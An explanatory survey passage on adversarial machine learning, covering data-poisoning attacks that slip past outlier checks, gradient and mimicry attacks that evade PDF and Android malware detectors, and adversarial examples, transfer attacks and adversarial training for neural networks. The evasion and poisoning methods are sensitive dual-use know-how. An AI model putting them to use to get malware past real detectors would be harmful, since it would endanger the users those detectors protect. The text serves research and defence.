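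Muñoz-González and colleagues tested the method on Spambase with 100 training emails. When the attacker controlled 15% of the training data, error rose to as much as 30% for two linear classifiers and 25% for a small neural network. They also tested whether the attacker needs to know the learning algorithm. Points computed for one linear classifier did about as much damage to the other, and some damage to the neural network. Points computed for the neural network did much less damage to the linear classifiers.

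With ten digits instead of two and 1,000 training images, adding less than 6% of poisoned data almost doubled the error of a linear classifier. The attacker could also target one kind of mistake. Less than 4% of poisoned data raised the share of misclassified 8s from about 20% to 50%, mostly because the classifier labeled them as 3s. Ten poisoned images among about 1,000 had no significant effect on a deep network with over 450,000 parameters, whereas the same number raised the error of a linear classifier from 2% to 4.3%. Muñoz-González and colleagues presented the deep network experiment as a proof of concept, and ten points are too few to show how a larger attack would affect the network.

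### A limit on the damage

These experiments show how much damage particular attacks did, but a defender also needs to know how much a better attack could do. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) calculated limits on that damage for a defender who removes outliers and then trains an SVM on the remaining points. They considered two outlier checks used together. The sphere check removes points too far from the average of their class. The slab check does the same but measures distance only along the line between the two class averages.

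Suppose the attacker adds εn points to n clean ones. The attacker wants a high loss on clean data, but Steinhardt and colleagues let the attacker maximise the loss on all the training data, including the poisoned points. This can only overestimate the damage, since no point has a negative loss. The attacker now maximises exactly what the learner minimises, so the bilevel problem becomes a zero-sum game, and the loss cannot exceed the solution of

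minimise over w: (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(w; xᵢ, yᵢ) + ε max ℓ(w; x, y)

The sum covers the clean points, and the maximum covers every point (x, y) that passes the checks. Any choice of w gives a valid limit. If some w has an average clean loss of 0.03 and the worst point that passes the checks has a loss of 1.5, then adding 3% poisoned data cannot push the loss above 0.03 + 0.03 × 1.5 = 0.075. A misclassified input has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the error is at most 7.5%.

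To find a good limit, the algorithm alternates between finding the worst permitted point for the current w and adjusting w to that point. The points it finds also form an attack. If the training loss from this attack is close to the limit, no other attack can raise the loss much further.

The result relies on two approximations. The data set must be large enough for the loss on training data to be close to the loss on new data, and the checks must not remove clean points that matter. The calculation also needs clean data, so Steinhardt and colleagues recommend it for assessing a defence during design rather than as a guarantee for a system already in use.

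They first assumed a defender who knows the true class averages. On 13,007 MNIST images of 1s and 7s, none of the attacks they tried raised the error above 4%, even with 30% poisoned data added, and the certified limit was 7%. On Dogfish, a set of 1,800 training images of dogs and fish, the figures were 4% and 10%. One of these attacks, which followed the gradient uphill as in the 2012 paper, was weaker than their own and seemed to get stuck at local peaks.

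Text was much easier to poison. On 25,000 film reviews from IMDB, adding 3% poisoned reviews raised the error in judging whether a review was favourable from 12% to 23%, although every poisoned review had passed the checks. The reviews contain 89,527 different words, most of them irrelevant to that judgement, which gives the attacker many ways to alter the data without making it look unusual.

A real defender has to estimate the class averages from data that may already contain poison. With up to 5% poisoned data, the two image sets, MNIST and Dogfish, were still safe. With 30%, the attacker could raise the error from 1% to 40% on MNIST and from 1% to 22% on Dogfish. The attack put most of its points in one place, which dragged the estimated average of a class towards them. This rotated the slab, so the poisoned points passed a check that would have removed them if the defender had known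 the true averages.

### Attacks that pass the checks

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), the same three researchers tested five checks for outliers. Besides the sphere and slab, these included removing points with an unusually high training loss or points far from their nearest neighbours. Adding 3% poisoned data that passed the checks raised the error of a spam filter trained on Enron email from 3% to 24%, and the error on the IMDB reviews from 12% to 29%.

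They constrained the attack's optimisation problem so that the poisoned points would pass the checks, and they placed those points close together. A check based on nearest neighbours can detect an isolated poisoned point, but it treats one surrounded by similar points as normal. Two distinct points, each repeated many times, are enough for such an attack. A search for duplicates would find exact copies, though an attacker might avoid detection by varying them slightly.

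This answers one objection to the 2012 experiments, since poisoned data need not be obvious outliers. The success on Enron and IMDB is weaker evidence about spam filters in use, because the attacker still chooses the labels. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, also criticise both this paper and the one on certified defences because some of their poisoned points were not valid inputs.

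### A cheaper attack on linear classifiers

The 2012 attack is slow because it retrains the classifier repeatedly. In *The Hammer and the Nut*, Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021) asked whether an attacker needs this retraining when the classifier is linear. Their attack does not use the classifier. It searches for the place where inputs of one class are most densely packed and puts a point there with the label of the other class. This requires only a sample of similar data, not the training set itself. Each point is a weighted combination of a few existing examples, so the attack adjusts about 15 numbers for an MNIST image instead of 784 pixels.

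They trained SVMs on 400 images of two digits and used each method to produce 100 poisoned points, which made up 20% of the final training set. The new method took about 11 seconds and the 2012 method took between 123 and 168 seconds. The damage was similar at C = 1, and the new method sometimes did more at C = 100. Both attacks did more damage with the larger C, which lets a single point have a larger multiplier. The difference in speed was greatest for logistic regression on colour photographs, where the 2012 method took nearly five hours and the new one took less than ten seconds.

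The result is surprising because, on a map of the validation loss for two well-separated classes, the solution to the bilevel problem lies far from the data, while the new method puts its points in the middle of the wrong class. Neither place is ideal for an attacker who expects the defender to clean the data. Points in the middle of the wrong class are far from their own class average, so the slab check would probably remove them when the classes are well separated. The attack shows that poisoning an undefended linear classifier takes little computation if the attacker can supply and label a fifth of the data.

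### Why some data sets resist

Suya and colleagues compared several of the strongest attacks on linear classifiers, always with 3% of poisoned data and no defence. The attacks did similar damage on any one data set, but the damage differed greatly between data sets. The table gives the results for linear SVMs, with errors and increases in percentage points:

| Data set | Error before | Increase | Separation / spread | Separation / range |
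|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 6 and 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| MNIST 1 and 7 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Adult | 21.5 | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Dogfish | 0.8 | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| MNIST 4 and 9 | 4.3 | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Enron | 2.9 | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron, filtered | 0.2 | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

The last two columns are based on the clean classifier's scores. Separation is the distance between the average scores of the two classes, and spread is the standard deviation of the scores within a class. Range is the difference between the highest and lowest scores a permitted input could have. On Enron the range is about a hundred times the separation, so one poisoned email can lie very far on the wrong side of the boundary. The hinge loss grows in proportion to that distance, so the learner reduces it even at the expense of many errors on ordinary mail. Pixel values have narrow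 limits, so the range for 1s and 7s is only about four times the separation.

The error before the attack does not predict the damage. Suya and colleagues made the filtered version of Enron by removing the 3% of emails nearest the boundary. This cut the initial error to 0.2% but left the filter just as easy to poison. The classifier for Adult started with the highest error and lost little more. (For this reason they calculated the last two columns only from inputs that the clean classifier got right.)

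They supported this explanation with a theorem about a simplified case. Each class follows a normal distribution along a line, with equal spread, and the learner chooses only the threshold and which side is positive. If poisoned points must lie between −u and u, the best attack places them only at those two extremes, with positive labels at −u and negative labels at u. The 2012 attack on a linear SVM had likewise ended in a corner of the permitted square. When the classes are far apart relative to their spread and u is small, even the best attack typically does little damage. For real data with many features, they proved only an upper limit on the error, and that limit grows with the range and the share of poisoned data.

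In the 2012 experiments, one poisoned image among 100 could add more than ten percentage points to the error on 1s and 7s in a run that favoured the attacker. In tests by Suya and colleagues on the same digits, newer attacks with 3% poisoned data added 2.4 points. Suya and colleagues criticise earlier evaluations for using very small samples of MNIST, and the comparison suggests that much of the original damage came from the tiny training set. These digits could still seem resistant because the attacks were weak, but Steinhardt and colleagues found a low certified limit for them under a stronger defence, which makes that less likely.

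Suya and colleagues also used their measures to examine why outlier removal helps. The best attack on Enron raised the error from 3.2% to 28.8% with the sphere and slab checks, and from 2.9% to 34.8% without them. The checks narrowed the range of permitted scores, and the ratio of separation to range rose from 0.01 to 0.11, while the ratio of separation to spread hardly changed. Suya and colleagues describe the link between these measures and the damage as a correlation. But when they gradually changed one measure and held the other fixed in a preliminary test on 1s and 7s, the damage also changed gradually.

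## Evading support vector machines that detect malicious PDF files

An attacker who cannot touch the training data can still use gradients to modify the malicious input. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), which first appeared at a conference in 2013, presents such an attack for SVMs and neural networks and reports tests on detectors of malicious PDF files. Attackers like PDF files because they can hold scripts and even whole programs. Earlier evasion methods, including the query-based ones, covered only linear classifiers and those whose blocked or accepted region is convex, but an SVM with an RBF kernel can have a boundary of almost any shape.

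### Lowering the score within a limit

Let g(x) be the classifier's score, positive for inputs it judges malicious, and let x⁰ be the attacker's original input. The attacker solves

minimise over x: g(x)

subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

where d measures the size of the change. The attack moves x in small steps in the direction in which g falls fastest. If a step goes beyond the limit, the attack moves x back to the edge of the permitted region, and it stops when further steps barely lower the score. An attacker who cannot see the classifier minimises a surrogate's score instead.

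For a linear classifier the gradient of g is w, wherever x lies. For an SVM with an RBF kernel it is

∇g(x) = −2γ Σᵢ αᵢyᵢK(x, xᵢ)(x − xᵢ)

A step against this gradient moves x away from malicious training points and towards legitimate ones. Nearby points have the most influence, because K shrinks with distance.

### Flat regions and the density term

This shrinking can also stop the attack. Suppose an RBF SVM with γ = 1 and C = 1 has only two training points, a malicious one at 0 and a legitimate one at 3. Both multipliers are 1 and b is 0, so

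g(x) = exp(−x²) − exp(−(x − 3)²)

and the boundary is at 1.5. An attack that starts at 0.5 moves right and crosses it. An attack that starts at −0.5 moves left, because that is the quickest way to get away from the malicious point. At −3 the score is only 0.0001, but it is still positive and the slope is almost zero, so the attack stalls without evading the classifier.

An attacker's surrogate can also be unreliable far from the training data. Training hardly constrains a classifier where there are no examples, so the surrogate may accept inputs there that the real classifier blocks.

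Biggio and colleagues therefore added a term that rewards closeness to legitimate examples:

minimise over x: g(x) − (λ/n) Σᵢ exp(−d(x, xᵢ)/h)

The sum covers n examples classified as legitimate and estimates, up to a constant factor, how densely such examples lie around x. The width h sets how far each example's influence reaches, and λ sets the weight of the term. In the two-point example with λ = 10 and h = 3, moving right from −0.5 raises g at a rate of 0.78 but lowers the density term at a rate of 1.04. So the attack now moves right, passes the malicious point and crosses the boundary.

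The density term usually makes the search less direct, so the attacker may need more changes to reach the same score. It can also lead the search away from regions without data, where some inputs would have evaded detection, as Biggio and colleagues point out in their later chapter on SVMs. This matters most when the attacker can make few changes.

### Digits and keyword counts

Biggio and colleagues first trained a linear SVM on 100 images of handwritten 3s and 7s and altered a 3 until the SVM classified it as a 7. They limited the total change in grey levels to 5,000, equivalent to turning about 20 of the 784 pixels from black to white. Without the density term, the score fell quickly, but the altered image looked only faintly like a 7. Adding the term slowed the fall and produced a final image that looked like a mixture of the two digits.

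The PDF experiments used 500 malicious files from the public Contagio collection and 500 harmless ones from the web, with half of the files for training and half for testing. Keywords in a PDF file indicate what kind of object each part contains, and the detectors used the counts of about 100 keywords as features. Removing an object can corrupt the file, while adding one is fairly easy, so the attacker could only increase the counts. The distance d was the number of keywords added, up to 50.

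Each detector's threshold was set to block 0.5% of harmless files. Each test set had roughly 250 harmless files, so 0.5% was about one file and the thresholds were imprecise, but the results still differed clearly between classifiers. The linear SVM missed almost all malicious files after 5 to 10 keyword additions, whatever the value of C. Its gradient never changes, so the attack kept adding the same keyword with the strongest effect. The RBF SVM missed fewer files for the same number of additions.

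The neural network seemed far more robust than either SVM because its score is nearly flat far from the boundary, so the attack without the density term stopped after a few steps for most files. Adding the term let the attack evade the network much more often, and also improved it against an RBF SVM that the attacker knew completely. Against the linear SVM, which has no flat regions, the term only slowed the attack down. A designer who had tried only the simpler attack would have overestimated the neural network's robustness and chosen it over the SVMs.

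Attackers with limited knowledge trained their surrogates on 100 files labelled by the detector they were attacking. Without the density term, they evaded the detectors only slightly less often than attackers with full knowledge. However, the 100 files came from the same collection as the detector's training data, and a real attacker could not rely on having such files.

### Enclosing the harmless class

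The two-point SVM accepts an input at 100, although that input resembles nothing in its training data. Raising b from 0 to 0.1 would limit the accepted inputs to those between about 1.7 and 4.5. Biggio and colleagues suggested training classifiers to enclose the legitimate class this tightly. The attacker then has to imitate legitimate files closely, which may be impossible for a file that must still contain a working exploit. This also causes more false positives, since the narrower region excludes an unusual but harmless file at 5.

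Biggio and Corona, in *One-and-a-half-class multiple classifier systems for secure learning against evasion attacks*, obtained tighter boundaries by combining ordinary classifiers with one-class classifiers, which model only a single class. They report better security on spam and malware without significantly reducing accuracy on unaltered inputs. Russu, Demontis and colleagues (2016), in *Secure Kernel Machines against Evasion Attacks*, achieved a similar effect with a single SVM by choosing a suitable kernel and penalising the two kinds of error unequally.

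### The PDFrate study

These experiments used detectors that the researchers had built themselves. In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014), Šrndić and Laskov attacked PDFrate, a research system that anyone could use online. PDFrate extracted 202 features from a file, such as its size, number of pages and the length of the author's name. A random forest of 1,000 decision trees then classified the file, and PDFrate reported the percentage of trees that labeled it malicious.

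Publications by PDFrate's developers described 135 of its features. Šrndić and Laskov could change 68 of these by adding content that PDF readers ignore. They could raise or lower 35 of the 68, and only raise the other 33. They also knew the learning algorithm and could obtain the training data, which consisted of 10,000 files from Contagio. To find out how much each kind of knowledge helped an attacker, they simulated attackers who knew only the features, attackers who also knew either the data or the algorithm, and attackers who knew all three.

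A random forest has no gradient to follow because its output changes in jumps, so Šrndić and Laskov ran the gradient attack with the density term against a surrogate SVM with an RBF kernel. In their other attack, mimicry, they copied the feature values of harmless files as far as possible. They tried 30 harmless files for each malicious one and kept the version that did best against a local classifier. They ran both attacks offline and submitted only the finished files to PDFrate.

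They attacked 100 malicious files from PDFrate's own training data, which should have been especially hard to disguise. Before the attack, 97 of them scored 100%. Afterwards the median score was between 28% and 42%, depending on the attack and the attacker's knowledge. With a threshold of 50%, at least three quarters of the files would have passed as benign in every setting except when an attacker who knew only the features used mimicry. A separate analysis service confirmed that the altered files were still malicious.

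Knowing the features helped the attacker most. An attacker who knew only the features could use the gradient attack to lower the median score to about 34%, only 6 percentage points above the best result with full knowledge. The surrogate model in that setting was a poor copy of PDFrate, since it was trained on newer files and classified only 61% of PDFrate's training data correctly. How well such attacks transfer from one model to another later became a major question in research on neural networks.

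Having PDFrate's training data helped the attacker predict PDFrate's scores. When Šrndić and Laskov trained a local random forest on their own data, it gave the altered files a median score of about 18%, while PDFrate gave them 37%. When they used PDFrate's training data, the local median was 29% and PDFrate's was 28%.

PDFrate was an easier target than many commercial products, whose features are secret or harder to control. Its developers did not retrain the version under attack, and it displayed an exact percentage when a verdict would have been enough. The study shows that an outsider could evade a detector in public use, but the added content was trivial to detect for anyone who knew what to look for, so a simple check might have caught it.

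### Preparing for the wrong attack

PDFrate's developers expected attackers to evade it by giving the six most informative features random values typical of harmless files, and they proposed altering some malicious training examples in the same way. Šrndić and Laskov called this vaccination and tested it on their own copy of the detector. It worked against the expected attack but gave no protection against mimicry, which reduced accuracy to below 10%. Vaccinating the detector with mimicry examples restored its resistance to mimicry.

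The defence thus works against any attack that the defender predicts correctly, but Šrndić and Laskov considered such prediction unrealistic. They suggested keeping the features secret, combining several classifiers, using features closer to the malicious code, and spreading the evidence over many features, as Globerson and Roweis had done to handle deleted words.

### Spreading the weights

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, spread the evidence by limiting each weight directly. They worked with Drebin, a linear SVM that detects malicious Android apps from yes-or-no features such as the permissions an app requests. Their Sec-SVM solves the ordinary SVM problem with one more constraint:

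lower limit ≤ wⱼ ≤ upper limit, for every feature j

Changing K yes-or-no features can lower a linear score by at most K times the largest absolute weight. That weight averaged about 2.5 in the ordinary SVM and 0.5 in Sec-SVM, so two changes could lower the ordinary SVM's score by up to 5, while the same drop in Sec-SVM's score would take at least ten. The designer can also set tighter limits on the weights of features that are easier to manipulate. These limits act much like the penalty on the largest weight that follows from Xu and colleagues' theorem.

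Demontis and colleagues tested about 127,000 apps and set the detection threshold to block 1% of harmless ones. When the attacker knew the classifier, the ordinary SVM's detection rate fell to 60% after two changes to each malicious app, while Sec-SVM's fell to that level after fifteen. Without an attack, Sec-SVM detected only slightly less malware than the ordinary SVM. Changes not aimed at the detector did far less harm, and a commercial tool for disguising program code never pushed detection below 90%, even for the ordinary SVM.

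With enough changes, mimicry made the features of malicious apps almost identical to those of harmless ones. Demontis and colleagues attributed this weakness to the features rather than to the learning algorithm. They doubted that an attacker could make that many changes without breaking the app or leaving traces.

### Feature space and problem space

That doubt is the main objection to most of these experiments. As with poisoned emails, an attack may compute feature values that no real object can have. In one example from Šrndić and Laskov, the gradient attack called for a file size of −426,760 bytes and an author's name that contained 11 characters but had a total length of 0. They changed what they could and hoped the result would be close enough. The real file in this case had 26,782 bytes.

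This problem had a greater effect on the attack that PDFrate's developers had anticipated and defended against. The attack was very effective when Šrndić and Laskov edited the feature values directly. When they built real files, only the first one or two changes had any effect, because changing more features unintentionally changed others too.

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, turned this into a general distinction. A feature-space attack changes the numbers x that the classifier receives. A problem-space attack changes the object itself, such as a file z, by a series of transformations T. If φ is the procedure that extracts the features, then

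φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

where δ is the change the attacker intended and η contains the side effects. Suppose a malicious file scores 2 on a linear classifier, and the attacker inserts something that should lower the score by 3. If the insertion also brings in supporting code that raises the score by 1.5, the file ends up at 0.5 and the classifier still blocks it.

For images the distinction hardly matters, because the attacker can set each pixel independently. For software, φ usually has no inverse and no gradient, and the attacker has to search among real objects. Pierazzi and colleagues list four things that a problem-space attack must specify:

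- which transformations are available
- which behaviour of the object must stay the same
- how the object can look plausible to a person who inspects it
- which automatic clean-up steps, such as the removal of unused code, it must survive

They also proved that a problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists within the limits that real objects impose on the features, and that the reverse holds if the attacker can produce every permitted combination of feature values in a real object. So a proof that no permitted change of features evades a classifier also rules out evasion by real files, as long as the permitted changes include every feature change possible in a real file.

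Pierazzi and colleagues showed that Drebin and Sec-SVM can be evaded even when the attacker works in the problem space, altering the apps themselves rather than just their features. They inserted parts of harmless apps into malicious ones, with perfect knowledge of the classifier and data on about 170,000 apps. They evaded both detectors with every app that their software could process without errors, usually in less than two minutes. Evading Sec-SVM required changing more features, but the size and other statistics of the altered apps were much the same for both detectors. One inserted piece of code can change many features at once, so the number of changed features overstates the attacker's effort.

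Their figures also suggest that spreading the weights can reduce detection even without an attack. Of 5,952 malicious test apps, the ordinary SVM caught 5,330 before any attack and Sec-SVM only 4,108. The attack is limited evidence because Pierazzi and colleagues checked only that the altered apps installed and started, and relied on the insertion method to preserve the malicious behaviour.

### Features an attacker cannot change

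If the choice of features causes the weakness, a designer can look for features that the attacker needs. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017) calls a feature conserved if changing it alone would break the malicious function. The study trained PDF detectors against feature-space attacks and then tested them on real altered files. This training was effective for detectors that examine a file's content but had limited effect for those that examine its structure. Keeping conserved features unchanged in the simulated attacks significantly improved both types of detector.

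Detectors trained against a feature-space model also resisted a wider range of real attacks than detectors trained against one specific real attack. This qualifies the objection to feature-space research. A simplified model of an attacker can predict a criminal's behavior poorly and still be useful for training, because it covers many possible attacks at once. Vaccination failed because it prepared the detector for only one attack.

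*Improving Robustness* tested particular attacks, whereas *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) set out to prove robustness against every change within a limit. It measured changes by how much of a PDF's object tree they affect. The best model was provably correct on 99.68% of test files under the permitted insertions and on 85.28% under the permitted deletions. It blocked only 0.56% of harmless files, so it did not achieve this robustness by blocking nearly everything. The proof does not cover larger changes.

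### Malware detectors in 2025 and 2026

Recent PDF detectors rely less on counts that an attacker can inflate. *Analyzing PDFs like Binaries* (2025) describes a classifier that represents a file as a graph of its objects and the references between them, and uses language models to encode each object. In the study's tests, it withstood all of the strongest attacks with real files and blocked 0.07% of harmless files. Earlier detectors with comparable robustness blocked 71 times as many harmless files. This is a large improvement on the detectors of 2013, although the classifier's robustness has not been proven mathematically.

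Researchers still disagree about how far adversarial training helps. *REPLICANT* (2026) counts it among the few defences that have consistently made malware detectors more robust. The study attacks Android detectors by inserting code from harmless apps, as Pierazzi and colleagues did. It trains a general policy to choose which code to insert, instead of solving a new optimisation problem for each app as earlier attacks did.

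*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) tested detectors that update themselves as malware changes and reached a less favourable conclusion, that adversarial training designed for images does not carry over to malware. Adversarial training on the original data was essential against a gradient attack on the features. Against an attack that altered the program files, it helped only marginally, while detection of unaltered malware became much worse. One undefended detector was surprisingly robust to that second attack. The two positions are compatible if the training examples have to resemble changes that a real program can undergo.

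Such examples are difficult to generate. *Phantomware* (2026) points out that a given malicious program may have no working variant that evades a given detector. Attack methods also differ widely in how many variants they produce, and the number can be zero, so a designer cannot rely on attacks for training data, especially when real samples are scarce. A failed attack is also hard to interpret, because it may mean that no evasive variant exists or, as with the neural network in 2013, that the search got stuck.

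## How the same attacks returned with neural networks and language models

In 2013 Biggio and colleagues evaded PDF malware detectors by following the gradient of the classifier's score. In December of that year, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, used gradients to alter photographs so that neural networks misclassified them. None of the paper's 13 references is about spam, malware or any other attack on a classifier. Over the next decade, neural network researchers studied surrogate models, worst-case training and poisoning, sometimes building on the earlier work and sometimes rediscovering its ideas.

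### Photographs that look unchanged

Szegedy and colleagues wanted to understand how networks represent images, not to study security. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give a different answer. According to Biggio and Roli, they expected the background or the object's shape to change. Instead, the altered photographs looked almost the same as the originals.

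For an image x with pixel values between 0 and 1, and a wrong class l, they wanted to

minimise over r: |r|

subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

This is close to Lowd and Meek's search for the minimal adversarial cost, with straight-line distance as the cost. Their attacker sees only the classifier's verdicts, while Szegedy and colleagues had access to the network itself and could use its gradients. An exact solution is hard to find for a neural network, so Szegedy and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss on class l, and adjusted the weight until a small change was enough to make the network choose class l.

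The method worked on every image they tried. They made AlexNet, a network for classifying photographs, label a range of pictures as ostriches. The average change was 0.0065 per pixel, less than two of the 255 steps between black and white. On handwritten digits, random noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them still left a network with 51% accuracy, while much smaller, deliberately chosen changes reduced accuracy to zero.

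Neural networks were not unusually fragile. An average change of 0.058 per pixel was enough to make one network for handwritten digits misclassify every training image. The figure was 0.065 for a second network and 0.062 for a linear classifier with a weak penalty on its weights. A much stronger penalty raised the linear classifier's figure to 0.14, but it also raised the ordinary test error from 7.4% to 20%. Lowd and Meek had seen the same effect in spam filters, where a stronger penalty forced spammers to add more words.

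In a linear classifier, the length of the weight vector w limits how far a change of a given size can move the score. Each layer of a neural network has a similar limit, and multiplying these gives a limit for the whole network. Szegedy and colleagues calculated limits between 2.75 and 11 for AlexNet's eight layers, which multiply to about 800,000. A limit this high allows a small change in the input to have a very large effect, but doesn't prove that any small change does. They suggested penalising high limits during training, as an SVM penalises the length of w.

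### Many small changes in one direction

Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples lie in rare pockets scattered among ordinary images, much as the rational numbers lie among the real ones. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simpler explanation, which applies to linear classifiers too. If an attacker can change each of n features by up to ε, the most damaging choice is to move every feature in the direction given by the sign of its weight. If the weights have an average size of m, the score changes by

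ε × m × n

Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, each weight is 0.05 or −0.05, and the attacker changes every pixel by 0.01 in whichever direction lowers the score. The score falls by 0.01 × 0.05 × 10,000 = 5, enough to take it from 2 to −3. With only 100 pixels, the same attack would lower the score by 0.05. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, so with 10,000 pixels they typically move the score by only about 0.05, because a sum of random signs grows with the square root of the number of pixels.

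Good word attacks, by contrast, depend on a few large weights, which the image attack doesn't need.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave much like linear classifiers near a given input, because designers build them from nearly linear parts to make them easier to train. They therefore needed only one gradient to attack a network. Their fast gradient sign method replaces x with

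x + ε sign(∇L)

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. With ε = 0.25 on handwritten digits, a neural network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A linear classifier misclassified 99.9%. The digits were still readable to people, although changes of this size are visible.

For logistic regression, the attack finds the exact worst case. Training against it means minimising the average of

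log(1 + exp(ε Σⱼ|wⱼ| − y(w·x + b)))

(The paper prints the formula with y outside the bracket, which gives the right sign only for y = 1.) This is the robust SVM problem with a separate budget for each example, but with a different loss function and a different limit on the changes. Goodfellow and colleagues also noticed that, unlike an ordinary penalty on the weights, this penalty stops mattering for examples the classifier gets right with enough confidence. Robust SVMs with separate and shared budgets differ in the same way. The paper cites neither Xu and colleagues nor any other early work on adversarial learning, so this appears to be a rediscovery.

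The linear explanation accounts for how small changes can add up, but it is incomplete for deep networks. A network made of piecewise linear parts divides its inputs into regions and is exactly linear within each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its adversarial version were in different regions, and that the network was less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The paper concluded that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation. Still, the success of one-step attacks suggests that many networks are close enough to linear for such attacks to work.

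### Transfer between different kinds of model

The PDF studies had shown that attacks prepared on a surrogate can transfer to the real classifier. Szegedy and colleagues found the effect independently. They altered digits to mislead one network and gave them to two others. The table shows how many each network got wrong:

| Change to the test digits | Original network | Different layers, same training images | Same layers, different training images |
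|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the minimum, about 0.06 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Enlarged to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise of 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The smallest change to an input that misleads one network often fails on another, but a somewhat larger change in the same direction is much more likely to work. An attacker using a surrogate model should therefore move the input well past that model's decision boundary, as Biggio and colleagues had assumed in their attack on SVMs.

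In *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow tested whether inputs altered to mislead one model would also mislead others. They used neural networks, logistic regression, SVMs, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers, which give an input the class of the most similar training example. An SVM misclassified 91.43% of the digits altered to mislead logistic regression, and a decision tree misclassified 87.42%. The neural network was the most resistant, misclassifying between 0.82% and 38.27% of the digits, depending on which model they were altered to mislead. A majority vote of all five models misclassified up to 44.14%.

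They then attacked models that Amazon and Google had trained for them on handwritten digits, using only the labels the models returned. They began by querying the target model with 100 digits and training a surrogate model on the labels. Next they shifted each digit in the direction to which the surrogate was most sensitive, labeled the new images the same way and retrained. Each round doubled the data, so three rounds brought the total to 800 queries. With changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, the attack made Amazon's model misclassify 96.19% of the test digits and Google's 88.94%.

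Papernot and colleagues took this as evidence that such attacks work on machine learning in general. The Amazon result is weaker evidence than it looks, because Amazon's documentation showed that its service used logistic regression. In tests by Papernot and colleagues, altered digits transferred between logistic regression models more than 94% of the time. They did not know what kind of model Google used. When they retrained the Google model with altered digits added to its training data, a new surrogate attack still succeeded 94.2% of the time. Lowd and Meek's retrained filters had done much better against padded spam, but the attacker in their test kept using the old word list.

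Papernot and colleagues built on the earlier work. They describe their paper as part of a series of security evaluations, and they cite Barreno and colleagues and the SVM studies by Biggio and his co-authors. But they write that previous work in the field assumed knowledge of the model, and they cite neither Lowd and Meek nor the PDFrate study.

Researchers disagree about why attacks transfer. Goodfellow and colleagues thought that models trained for the same task learn similar weights. In their test, when a linear classifier and a deep network both misclassified a digit altered to mislead the network, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. The 2020 survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* called the reasons unknown but described a 2019 proposal by Ilyas and colleagues that the weakness comes from features in the data that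 predict the class well but are easy to alter. Under this proposal, different models learn to rely on the same features. Similarly, two spam filters trained on the same mail are likely to share many good words.

### Min-max training of neural networks

Szegedy and colleagues had also mixed adversarial examples into the training data, mainly to improve accuracy on ordinary images. A network's test error fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% with only a penalty on the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues reduced the computation this required by using their one-step attack. The share of altered digits that misled their network fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, but they tested the network with the same attack they had used in training.

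Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started from the goal instead of from a particular attack. They chose a set S of permitted changes and trained the network to

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [the maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)]

where θ stands for all the network's parameters. If θ is the weights and offset of a linear classifier and L is the hinge loss, this is the robust SVM problem with a separate budget for each example, apart from the penalty on w. With a linear classifier, the worst change is easy to compute exactly and the outer problem is convex. With a neural network, the attacker's problem can have many local peaks and the learner's problem many local minima.

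Mądry and colleagues approximate the worst change with projected gradient descent, or PGD. Like Biggio and colleagues' attack on PDF detectors, PGD takes small steps along the gradient without leaving S, but it starts at a random point in S. The network then takes one training step on the altered images. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions. If δ* is the worst change, the gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to θ equals the gradient of the ordinary loss at x + δ*. The theorem's conditions don't hold here, because common networks are not smooth and PGD only approximates δ*, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily in training.

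To check how closely projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates the worst-case loss, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2018) restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. It reached many different peaks of similar height, so they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. This is good evidence that PGD is a strong attack, though it can't rule out a much higher peak that gradients rarely lead to. In the 2017 abstract, they promised a guarantee that "would protect against any adversary". The 2018 conference version limits this to a well-defined class of adversaries.

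The results also depended on the images:

| | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change per pixel | 0.3 of the range | 8 of 255 steps |
| Accuracy without an attack | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Accuracy under the strongest attack tested | 89.3% | 45.8% |

With ordinary training, the same kind of network classified 95.2% of the unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, so the defence lowered accuracy on these images by about 8 percentage points. Training also took about eight times as long, because each training step needed seven steps of PGD. Networks that were too small learned to give the same answer for every image, much as Zhou and colleagues' SVM seems to have labelled every web page as spam.

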